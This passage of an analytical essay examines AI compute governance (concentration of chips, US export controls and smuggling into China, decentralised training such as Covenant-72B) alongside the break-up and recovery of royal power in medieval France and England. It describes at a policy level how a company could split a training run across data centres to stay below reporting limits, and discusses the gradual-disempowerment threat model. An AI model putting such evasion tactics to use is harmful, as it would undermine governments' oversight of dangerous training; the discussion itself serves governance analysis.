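These add up to about 6.1 million. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were running, so the five developers were using 38 to 51 percent of those. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and other uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. An inspector who watched only the five developers could miss half or more of the world's AI compute.

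Computing power may become more concentrated. In a simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their combined share would reach 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

A company that rents out computing power can cut off the developers who use it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest AI clouds, according to Epoch AI, and Google also competes with the developers who rent from it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay another competitor, xAI (now part of SpaceX), up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre and part of another. But an owner that cut off such a large tenant would lose an enormous amount of rent, and Anthropic has spread its leases among several owners.

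### Training a model, running many agents, running one copy

How much a government can achieve by controlling compute depends on what it wants to stop.

| Task | Hardware needed | What control of compute can do |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | 10,000 to 100,000 chips working together | Find the site, refuse it chips or cut its power |
| Run a very large number of agents | Thousands of chips or more, depending on the number | Limit how many agents run, mainly through cloud owners |
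| Run one copy | A few chips, or one graphics card for a small model | Very little |

Computing power gives a central authority more control over training AI models than over running them, because training needs a great deal of hardware at once, while the work of running a model can be divided into small pieces. Suppose eight chips can run one copy of a model, and that copy can drive fifty agents. A company that wants a million agents would need 160,000 chips, which it could hardly hide from its suppliers, but a criminal who wants fifty would need only eight, which are easy to hide.

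Publishing a model's weights doesn't give everybody the same power. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) stress in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that running an open-weight model at scale still takes specialised hardware that most people can't afford. If a harm requires a very large number of agents, such as a million doing research or flooding a country with propaganda, a government can still limit it by controlling compute. Those controls wouldn't limit attacks that need few agents, such as a break-in to a hospital's network that takes only fifty.

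*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that even a loose network of volunteers has some identity an inspector could check. A single private machine has none, so the only option left is to regulate the chip before somebody takes it home.

Even control of training weakens with time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 50,000 chips to train today, it would take about 1,850 in three years at the slowest rate, or 14 in two years at the fastest. The range is too wide to predict how long a limit on large training runs would prevent anyone from training such a model.

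Running an agent also takes less computing power than it used to. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times, so the same amount of computing power could support nearly 1.8 times as many agents as the year before.

Barnett concludes that governments should act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Under his proposed agreement, states would ban training above a set amount of compute, move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. People could keep using existing models. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well, and no state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

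This system would be very intrusive. Barnett mentions regular interviews with researchers about their work, and rival inspectors checking that chips are switched off. He also wants governments to limit small buyers' purchases of AI chips and steer those buyers towards renting. That would make chips easier to track, but it would also give more power to the cloud owners, whom many critics already call feudal lords. Kryś and colleagues point out that spreading AI more widely could protect people and countries from losing influence to a few companies. Someone who fears those companies more than they fear a dangerous model has good reason to oppose much of Barnett's plan.

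### Export controls and the ways round them

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close that gap. The Commerce Department bureau that licenses exports says remote access should not let anyone get around the existing limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

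Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, less than a tenth of what Barnett thinks a frontier training run needs.

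The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers. It makes it harder for chip factories to treat a doubtful customer's design as harmless. It also formally abolishes an export category for certain model weights, which the previous administration created in January 2025, so American export policy now relies even more on controlling chips.

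It is too early to tell whether the rule will work. A seller has to know, or have reason to know, who will use the chips, and a customer can hide behind a shell company. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government can't tell how Chinese companies use compute or evade the controls unless cloud providers check who their customers are.

Smuggling shows how easily a government can lose track of chips after the first sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the AI compute in China and 3 percent of the world's.

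The estimate combines two kinds of evidence. The first is indictments and news reports about chips that left the legal supply chain. In one case, prosecutors say several employees of the American company Supermicro helped divert servers worth $2.5 billion. Such cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. The second is reporting that counted dealers in China and asked how much they sell. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that the known cases are most likely about a quarter of the total, but allows for anything from a tenth to four-fifths.

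Customs records are further evidence of this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. More recently, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company on suspicion of helping to smuggle servers with Nvidia parts, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

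China also makes chips, but far too few to replace Nvidia's. In 2025 Huawei was reportedly aiming to produce 400,000 of its main AI chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* judged this too few for frontier training, because many developers shared the chips and defects were common. Epoch AI now expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

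Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips but not those its companies rented abroad. That is only slightly more than OpenAI was using. Supporters of the controls can fairly argue that they limited China's compute despite the smuggling. But nobody knows how much China would have bought without the controls, and for part of 2025 its own government discouraged purchases of an Nvidia chip that the US government had allowed.

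Critics of the controls have a strong argument too. Chinese developers have kept their open-weight models within months of the best American ones with about a tenth of the world's compute. The controls also give China a reason to build a complete supply chain of its own, which would leave the United States with much less to withhold. The shortage of memory currently makes such a supply chain look many years away.

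### Training over the internet

The owners of many small groups of chips might escape these controls by combining their chips over the internet. Kryś and colleagues call this "decentralised" training, in which many people contribute machines and nobody is in charge. They distinguish it from "distributed" training, in which one company coordinates data centres in several places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Distributed training mainly helps the largest companies, which can use it when no single site has enough electricity. Decentralised training could produce a model that no company or government had agreed to.

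Slow connections are the main technical problem with training a model over the internet. In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the groups share the changes they computed for the weights and apply the average, so all the copies stay identical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model with 671 billion parameters would take about 5,000 years to train this way over typical home connections.

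The solution is to synchronise less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant, or node, trains its copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps and then shares the total change, which cuts traffic by up to a factor of 500. Nodes can reduce traffic further by sending only the largest changes, rounded off, and saving the remainder for the next exchange.

These savings make training less efficient, because the copies diverge while they train separately. Going from one node to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. If that trend continued, a network of 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

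*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test so far, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission. Automatic checks scored each participant's work and selected up to 20 contributions per round. Participants trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, compressed by a factor of more than 146. Exchanging changes only every 30 steps and compressing them cut the traffic by a factor of more than 4,000.

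The model did about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text. It scored higher on a broad test of knowledge (67.1 percent to 65.6) but lower on a test of common sense (80.6 to 84.3). LLaMA-2 came out in 2023, so the model was far behind the frontier, but it does show that slow connections and unvetted strangers don't necessarily ruin a fairly large model.

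Covenant-72B depended more on central suppliers than its openness suggests. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips, and participants exchanged their work through storage run by a single company, Cloudflare. Decentralised training can avoid the need for a large data centre, but it still uses chips from the same few factories.

It also remains very small. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. But they had been growing about 20 times a year, compared with 5 times at the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20/5, or 4, each year. The time needed to close it would be

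t = ln 1000 / ln 4 ≈ 6.91 / 1.39 ≈ 5.0 years.

Epoch AI gives five and a half years. The difference is probably due to rounding, since a gap of 2,000 instead of 1,000 would also give five and a half.

Epoch AI doubts that the trend will last that long, because a volunteer or commercial network would need an enormous number of chips. It looked at two earlier networks to see how large one might become. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, could have trained a GPT-4-scale model in about 100 days. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, enough to buy one very large AI data centre. From these examples, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their late-2025 size.

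| Possible limit | Time to reach it at 20 times a year | How far ahead the frontier would still be |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times the 2025 size | 1.3 years | About 160 times |
| 5,000 times the 2025 size | 2.8 years | About 20 times |

Epoch AI says the fast growth of decentralised training could last three to six years, but at 20 times a year it would reach even the higher limit in less than three. After that, it would fall behind again unless it found a new source of chips. Kryś and colleagues point out that large companies can also adopt any improvement in the methods.

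Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, is much more optimistic. Long, who works for Pluralis, a company that develops decentralised training, argues that a network could attract far more compute than any company if it paid contributors with a share in the finished model. Bitcoin's machines used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use about a quarter of a gigawatt.

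That comparison is misleading, because AI hardware costs far more than Bitcoin hardware that uses the same amount of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the money invested in Bitcoin's machines would pay for only about one gigawatt of AI data centre. Long is right that payment attracts more machines than goodwill does, but contributors would be bidding for chips against some of the richest companies in the world.

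Long accepts that nobody could switch off a model split across such a network, but argues that its openness and shared ownership would make it safer overall than a model controlled by one company. This might be true for an ordinary fault that outsiders could spot and vote to correct. The argument is much less convincing if the model is doing serious harm and most of its owners are making money from it.

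More immediately, someone could use the same methods to hide a large training run among ordinary cloud customers. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the trick of splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting limit. Suppose a company rents 700 H100s from each of twenty unrelated data centres. Each set is below the limit in the November rule, but the total of 14,000 is enough for a training run at the low end of Barnett's range. The rule counts linked data centres together, but it may be hard to apply when the only link is a customer who exchanges files between them every half hour. Cloud providers would have to compare customer lists to notice, and many of them are competitors.

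*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this loss of visibility as the strongest argument against relying on compute, and warns that governments might lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade. Epoch AI's numbers make undetected frontier training seem unlikely for volunteers, but more plausible for a rich company or a state that already has the chips and only needs to hide how it uses them.

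### Who holds the chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that controlling them restricts everyone downstream. It is useful to a central authority only if that authority controls it. ASML is subject to Dutch law, TSMC to Taiwanese law, and the largest memory makers to South Korean law. Most of the leading chip designers and cloud owners are American. None of these governments owns the whole chain, and private companies run most of the operations within each country.

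The United States comes closest to being a single centre. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there, compared with about 10 percent in China. American export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The US government could probably restrain any one of the five largest owners through its courts and export controls.

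However, stopping a supply is much easier than directing what people do with it. If ASML, TSMC or the memory makers stopped selling, AI development everywhere would slow down. But a Dutch minister who can block the sale of a lithography machine can't tell an American company how to train its models, or find out what it is doing with the chips it already has. Commanding the whole system would require all of these governments to agree on the same rules and keep enforcing them.

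The companies have their own interests too. In *Import AI 439*, Clark observes that about five companies, all American, now determine the frontier of AI, and that there might be ten in a few years. Clark calls decentralised training a "political technology" because universities, governments and independent groups could use it to pool their compute and take part. If it fails, these groups will have to accept whatever models and terms the companies offer. Power would then be concentrated in the companies, but a government would not necessarily control it.

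Barnett thinks an agreement to restrain AI could start with the United States and China, each of which would bring in its allies. The Soviet Union and the United States accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust, so such an agreement isn't impossible. But it would still leave two centres of power, and neither could make the other obey. Control of computing power may therefore prevent a break-up like the one around 1000, when power passed to the lords of single castles, but not one like the division of 843, when a few kings each ruled a large territory with no one above them.

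After 843 the Carolingian kings began to compete for the support of the same magnates. The countries most likely to be in the magnates' position now are those that both the United States and China want as customers, such as Malaysia and Brazil. The November rule treats these countries as places from which chips might leak to China. They have little room to bargain while Huawei makes so few chips. If Huawei can ever export chips in large numbers, each of them could respond to an American condition by asking what China would offer instead.

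## What fragmentation led to, and how kings regained control

Rivalry between kings let their magnates bargain for more land and offices, and Charles the Bald lost much of his power that way. But some social scientists think the bargaining that weakened medieval kings eventually made western Europe unusually stable and free. If they are right, people might be better off if no government can command every holder of AI.

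### Long reigns and weak kings

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares how long monarchs ruled in western Europe and in the Islamic world before 1500. In the eighth century, reigns in the two regions were similar in length. Later, Christian kings ruled longer than Muslim sultans, partly because their subjects overthrew them less often.

Blaydes and Chaney trace the difference to how rulers raised armies. A western king who could not collect enough tax to hire soldiers got them from landholders, who brought their own horses, armour and men. He had to bargain with them, and they had less reason to depose a king who kept his agreements. Sultans relied on mamluks, slaves imported from non-Muslim lands to serve as soldiers, so local notables had little to bargain with. Blaydes and Chaney suggest that this may be why England, and not Egypt, had the Glorious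 Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced a king and limited the powers of the crown.

Koyama, writing for Broadstreet, calls Blaydes and Chaney's paper one of his favourites but finds mistakes in its history. The Roman tax system had decayed, and rulers had turned to levies, long before Charlemagne. The massed charge of armoured horsemen, which they place in Charlemagne's time, dates from around 1100. Social scientists have cited the paper more than 300 times, but as far as Koyama can tell, historians have ignored it, mainly because they distrust the word "feudalism".

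Those mistakes weaken the explanation more than they weaken the figures, but the timing is a bigger problem. Koyama puts the divergence in the tenth century, but Salter and Young (2023), in *The Medieval Constitution of Liberty*, read the same data as showing that it began around Charlemagne's time and was statistically significant by 1000. If they are right, kings began to stay in power longer while the empire was at its most united, so fragmentation can't have started the trend.

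The length of a reign also reveals little about how much power a king had or how peasants lived. Robert II, Henry I and Philip I of France ruled for 35, 29 and 48 years between 996 and 1108, and few French kings have had less power. A duke who already did as he liked in Normandy had little to gain by taking the throne. An AI regulator with little power might likewise keep its office and title for decades because no company thinks removing it is worth the trouble.

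### Divided power and constitutional government

Salter and Young make a broader case for divided power. They describe a medieval lord as owning a right to govern, and argue that this ownership leads to good government under two conditions. The lord must keep the gains from governing well and lose income if he ruins his villages. He must also be strong enough that nobody can take his right without his agreement. Changes then tend to come through bargains that benefit both sides. In their view, such bargains over several centuries produced parliaments, self-governing towns and Magna Carta, the 1215 charter in which King John of England accepted limits on his power.

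In 1126, Louis VI of France marched against the count of Auvergne, who had been harassing the bishop of Clermont. The count's lord was Duke William of Aquitaine, himself a vassal of Louis. William objected that the king had no right to deal with the count directly, and asked him to hear the case at the royal court, where William would speak for the count. Louis agreed, although he had an army in the field.

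The argument is hard to test. Salter and Young do not set out to prove that medieval liberties caused Europe's later wealth, and they allow for very long delays between the two. Peasants mostly took no part in the bargains, and a lord could increase his income by taking more from them as well as by governing them better. Lords strong enough to resist a king could also use that strength to protect abuse. In his essay for Rorotoko, Bisson sets Magna Carta, the charter of rights that English barons won from their king, beside a crisis in Catalonia between 1173 and 1205, in which barons and castellans defended harsh lordship over peasants against the king and the church.

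AI companies only partly meet the first of Salter and Young's conditions. A company that profits from its model has good reason to look after paying customers, but much less reason to protect strangers from customers who use the model for fraud.

### The Peace of God

The bishops of Aquitaine tried to limit violence without waiting for a king. At Charroux in 989 they issued three decrees, translated in the Internet Medieval Sourcebook's *Peace of God* (1996), that cursed anyone who broke into a church, stole a poor man's animals or attacked an unarmed clergyman, unless he made amends. According to Salter and Young, another 26 councils followed in France and Catalonia over the next fifty years. Bishops brought out saints' relics and had the district's armed men swear to keep the peace. A man who broke his oath risked exclusion from the sacraments, which most people took very seriously.

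From 1027 some councils added a Truce of God, which banned fighting at certain times. The 1063 terms for the diocese of Thérouanne, in the University of Oregon's *Truce of God*, banned fighting from sunset on Wednesday to sunrise on Monday, but still allowed it for the other two and a half days of the week. Anyone who broke the truce faced thirty years of exile.

Head (1987), in *Andrew of Fleury and the Peace League of Bourges*, notes that the archbishop of Bourges's militia was the only attempt in the movement's early years to enforce the peace by arms. Knights slaughtered the militia in 1038, which showed how little the bishops could do to a lord who did not fear for his soul.

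Salter and Young think the councils were mostly about who could use force and against whom. One council of about 993 forbade men to seize peasants for ransom, but a lord could still coerce his own serfs. In a declared feud, he could also attack his enemy's peasants, because they counted as the enemy's property. The encyclopedia entry *Peace of God* credits the movement with "a qualified success" and adds that England, which had a strong monarchy, never really had such a movement. French kings later took over the idea, and in 1155 Louis VII proclaimed a ten-year peace for his whole kingdom.

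Voluntary agreements among AI companies have the same strength and weakness. A company with shareholders and government contracts has a lot to lose if its auditors report that it broke a promise, but someone running a downloaded model under a false name has made no promise and has no reputation to protect.

### Norman England

England stayed united after 1066, apart from a civil war between 1139 and 1154, even though it had most of the conditions that supposedly broke up France. William the Conqueror gave the land of the defeated English nobles to his followers, who held it from him directly or through another lord. They built castles across the country, many hundreds of them by the estimates Horrocks reports. Horrocks also quotes the chronicler Orderic Vitalis, who thought the English resisted so weakly because they had hardly any castles.

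William had taken over a working government. England was already divided into shires, each with a sheriff whom the king could dismiss, and it had public courts, a land tax and a single coinage. William kept all of these and held roughly a fifth of the land himself. In 1086 his officials surveyed who held what land, producing Domesday Book, and he made the important landholders swear loyalty to him, even if they held their land from somebody else. Most great barons had estates scattered over several shires, so few had a solid block of territory that they could turn into a principality. They were also a small group of foreigners in a hostile country and needed a king to lead them.

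The civil war began much as the Carolingian break-up had, with two claimants who needed the same people's support. Henry I died in 1135, and his nephew Stephen took the crown before Henry's daughter Matilda could. From 1139 the two sides fought, and both gave away land and castles to win supporters. Barons built more castles without permission, and a few minted their own coins.

In 1153 the two sides agreed that Matilda's son Henry would succeed Stephen and that the castles built during the war should be demolished. Henry II became king the following year. He demanded the return of royal castles and estates, besieged the few magnates who refused, and had recovered most of what he wanted within about three years. He could act quickly because the sheriffs, the courts and the treasury had survived the war, even if they had worked badly during it. A French king in 1000 had no comparable officials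 in most of his kingdom.

### From Paris to Normandy

When Hugh Capet became king in 987, he controlled little beyond the country around Paris and Orléans, and even there castellans could block the road between the two cities. For more than a century, the main achievement of his family, the Capetians, was to keep the throne. They were partly lucky, because every king had a son to succeed him. The early kings also had that son crowned during their own lifetimes, so nobody had to bid for supporters in a disputed succession. Bisson points out that kings in France and England established themselves by putting down the castellans, whereas dynastic quarrels long delayed this in Germany.

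Louis VI, who became king in 1108, started with castles within a few days' ride of Paris. He spent much of his reign besieging them, and destroyed one, Le Puiset, three times. His retreat from the Auvergne in 1126 shows that he still could not punish a duke's vassal without going through the duke.

Louis VI's grandson, Philip II, was strong enough to enforce a judgment against a powerful vassal. In 1202 some barons from Poitou complained to Philip about their lord, King John of England, who held Normandy, Anjou and other French lands as Philip's vassal. Philip summoned John to his court. When John did not come, the court declared his French lands forfeit, and by 1204 Philip had conquered Normandy. The complaint gave Philip a legal reason to attack, and he had the money and soldiers to do it.

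Philip's officials helped to supply that money. Before he left on crusade in 1190, he ordered his *baillis*, who supervised the royal estates, to hold a court every month where people could bring complaints, and to report in Paris every four months. He paid them wages instead of giving them land, and could move or dismiss them. In 1254 his grandson Louis IX forbade *baillis* to buy land in their districts or marry their children there without his permission, because Carolingian counts had established themselves locally in these ways. Under Louis, the royal court in Paris also began to hear regular appeals against lords' judgments. Each appeal gave the king information about a lord's territory and a reason to interfere in it.

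Conquering Normandy helped French kings pay for further conquests, because the duchy was rich and its dukes had left an efficient treasury. But the kings still granted large territories to their younger sons. In 1363 John II gave the duchy of Burgundy to his son Philip, and a century later Philip's great-grandson was at war with the crown.

### The towns' price for supporting the king

Money also came from the towns, which grew quickly after about 1000. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that kings and townspeople became allies because both feared the lords. Koyama (2026), in *Adam Smith and the Role of the Towns in Feudal Europe*, turns this into a game in which any two of the three can join against the third. The king does better with the towns than with the lords when

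(1 − α)τW + m(W) > c + m_L.

W is the towns' wealth and τ is the king's tax rate. The first term is the extra tax the king collects when the towns cooperate, since towns he has abandoned to the lords hide their wealth and pay only a fraction α of the tax. The second term, m(W), is the value of the towns' militias and loans. The king must weigh these gains against c, the cost of subduing the lords, and m_L, the military help the lords would have given him.

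Suppose the tax rate is 20 percent, hostile towns pay half of it, and militias and loans are worth 8 percent of the towns' wealth. Fighting the lords costs 12, and their help would have been worth 10.

| | Towns worth 100 | Towns worth 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tax from friendly towns | 10 | 20 |
| Militias and loans | 8 | 16 |
| Total gain from the towns | 18 | 36 |
| Cost of fighting the lords and losing their help | 22 | 22 |
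| The king's better ally | The lords | The towns |

The king switches to the towns' side when they are worth a little over 122. The towns must also accept him, which they do if royal protection beats what the lords offer by more than the extra tax they would pay the king.

Philip II won the support of towns by granting them charters. He issued 28 between 1204 and 1214, many of them in newly conquered Normandy and in places where he expected an attack. An earlier royal charter, for the town of Lorris, shows the kind of terms kings offered. Residents paid fixed rents, owed only one day of local military service, and could travel to market without harassment. But Philip did not support towns on principle, and in 1199 he abolished the self-governing commune at Étampes.

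Alliances differed under other kings. London joined the barons against King John of England in 1215, after years of heavy taxes and a military defeat that made his protection less valuable. In Germany, Frederick II needed the princes' knights for his wars in Italy, so in 1220 and again in 1231–32 he gave up his rights to found towns, build castles and mint coins in their territories.

The model can produce only one outcome for the whole kingdom, as Koyama acknowledges, so it has trouble with cases where towns choose different sides. In 1465, for example, a league of princes including the duke of Burgundy fought Louis XI of France. Tours and Orléans stayed loyal, while many Norman towns supported the princes. The model also assumes, without showing why, that lords lose military strength as towns get richer. Smith thought lords had spent their money on luxuries such as diamond buckles rather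 than on armed followers. The political scientist Barry Weingast argues instead that lords near towns could dismiss their soldiers because the countryside had already become safer.

In the model, the alliance between the king and the towns eventually undermines itself. Tax revenue makes the king stronger every year while the lords get weaker. Once the lords are no longer a threat, he doesn't need the towns' help and can treat their rights as favours to grant or withdraw. In France, regular taxes and artillery completed the change. War with England made national taxes more or less permanent after 1360, Charles VII created a standing army in 1445, and his artillery helped him retake Normandy's fortresses in 1449 and 1450. Great nobles still raised armies against the crown as late as the Fronde, a series of civil wars that ended in 1653.

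| Step in France | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| The Capetians keep the crown but control little beyond Paris and Orléans | 987–1108 | 121 |
| Louis VI subdues the castellans near Paris | 1108–1137 | 29 |
| Philip II appoints salaried officials and more than triples the royal lands | 1180–1223 | 43 |
| Louis IX restricts his officials and hears regular appeals | 1226–1270 | 44 |
| Kings secure regular taxes and then a standing army | 1360–1445 | 85 |
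| Great nobles lose the ability to make war on the crown | 1445–1653 | 208 |

### When rulers no longer need people

Even a medieval lord who treated his peasants badly needed them alive to plough his fields. The king needed them too, since his taxes and soldiers ultimately came from the same villages.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection. States treat their citizens tolerably well partly because of elections and laws, and partly because they need their citizens' taxes, work and military service. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him, and police can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. If AI systems do most of the work, a government can fund itself by taxing AI profits. If they also do the policing, there may be nobody left to refuse orders. People could still vote and might even be richer than before,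 but a government that ignored them would lose very little. This would be true even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted.

The best evidence Kulveit and colleagues offer comes from states funded largely by oil. Such governments need less from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens.

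The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people from 1348 and made workers scarce. Koyama notes that this improved workers' bargaining position in the west. In much of eastern Europe, where towns were weaker, lords eventually tied peasants more firmly to the land. Being needed did not guarantee peasants good treatment, because lords could stop them from leaving instead of treating them better. But it did give lords a reason to keep their peasants alive, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the owners of AI might not have even that reason to keep other people alive.

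This also weakens the case for divided power. In Salter and Young's account, a lord governs well because his income depends on the people he governs. Ten rival companies that earned most of their income from the work of AI systems could check one another effectively and still have little reason to care about the public.

### When one holder can harm everyone

Castellans did mostly local damage. A cruel lord near Mâcon could ruin the villages within a day's ride, but he was no threat to a peasant in Normandy. Distance would not protect people from some AI capabilities. If a model could guide its user through making a contagious pathogen, for example, one user could cause deaths on every continent.

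Each additional holder of a dangerous AI model adds to the risk for everyone, because any one of them could cause a worldwide disaster. Suppose each feudal lord had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of ruining his own district. Over a century, a thousand lords would ruin about one district, and the other 999 would survive. If each holder of a dangerous AI model has the same annual chance of causing a worldwide disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is about 1 percent with ten holders and about 63 percent with a thousand.

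This is the strongest reason to doubt that a fragmented world of AI would turn out as well as Europe did. Europe could experiment with hundreds of small governments because most failures stayed small. The argument applies only to capabilities that can do harm on that scale and that defenders can't easily counter, which excludes most uses of AI. It also applies to governments. Cutting the number of holders from a thousand to one would remove many chances of an accident, but nobody could resist the remaining holder if it were malicious.

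### Could governments recover as kings did?

Modern governments already have taxes, salaried officials and courts, which took the French kings longest to build. A state that lost control of AI companies today would therefore resemble England in 1154 more than France in 1000, and it might regain control within a few years, provided those institutions still worked. Governments mostly lack staff who understand advanced models, since many people with that knowledge work for the companies.

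Appeals also have a fairly close counterpart. If a cloud owner cuts off a small business or an AI company misleads its customers, the victims can go to a regulator, who gains inside information and a legal reason to act. Businesses that depend on AI, such as banks, hospitals and insurers, could play the role that towns did. They would gain from predictable rules and might support a government that enforced them. But if the government's restrictions harmed them more than the cloud and AI companies' abuses did, they could side with those companies, as London sided with the barons.

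Very few can afford advanced data centres, as was true of royal artillery. But large cannon made old castle walls much less useful, while a government with a better model does not stop other people's models from working. The Capetian kings also had the advantage of pursuing much the same aims for generations, which elected governments rarely do. The American export category for model weights, for example, lasted less than two years.

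Time is a more serious difficulty. The best closed models are now up to about seven months ahead of comparable open ones. Philip II's reign of 43 years was more than seventy times as long as that, and even Henry II's three years were about five times as long. The castles Henry pulled down stayed down, but nobody can recall a published model. If people had already copied a dangerous one, a recovery of control that started afterwards would come too late, however fast it went.

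One reply is that AI could make central enforcement much cheaper and faster. Automated inspectors could read every log a cloud provider keeps, compare customer lists across dozens of companies and look for missing chips in customs records. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that AI officials, if a government can control them, would not take bribes or build independent power bases. The Carolingians could not stop their officials from doing so. When Charles the Bald sent an official to Anjou, he had to worry that the man would marry into a local family and leave the county to his son.

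That condition is hard to meet. If all the inspectors ran on one model, a single fault could make them all fail at once, and companies could use their own AI to hide what they were doing. Some searches would be very intrusive even if they were cheap, because the only sure way to find a copied model on a home computer is to search every home computer.

Automated enforcement could also free a government from depending on people who can refuse its orders. Charles lost his army in 858 because his men could desert him, and much of what Salter and Young admire in medieval government came from rulers' fear that others would refuse them. The French kings needed the towns as allies for centuries before they were strong enough to dictate to them. A government with obedient AI inspectors and tax revenue from AI companies might never need allies. It could keep human judges and officers in the chain of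 command so that somebody could still refuse an unlawful order, but this would slow enforcement, and speed was the main reason for automating it.
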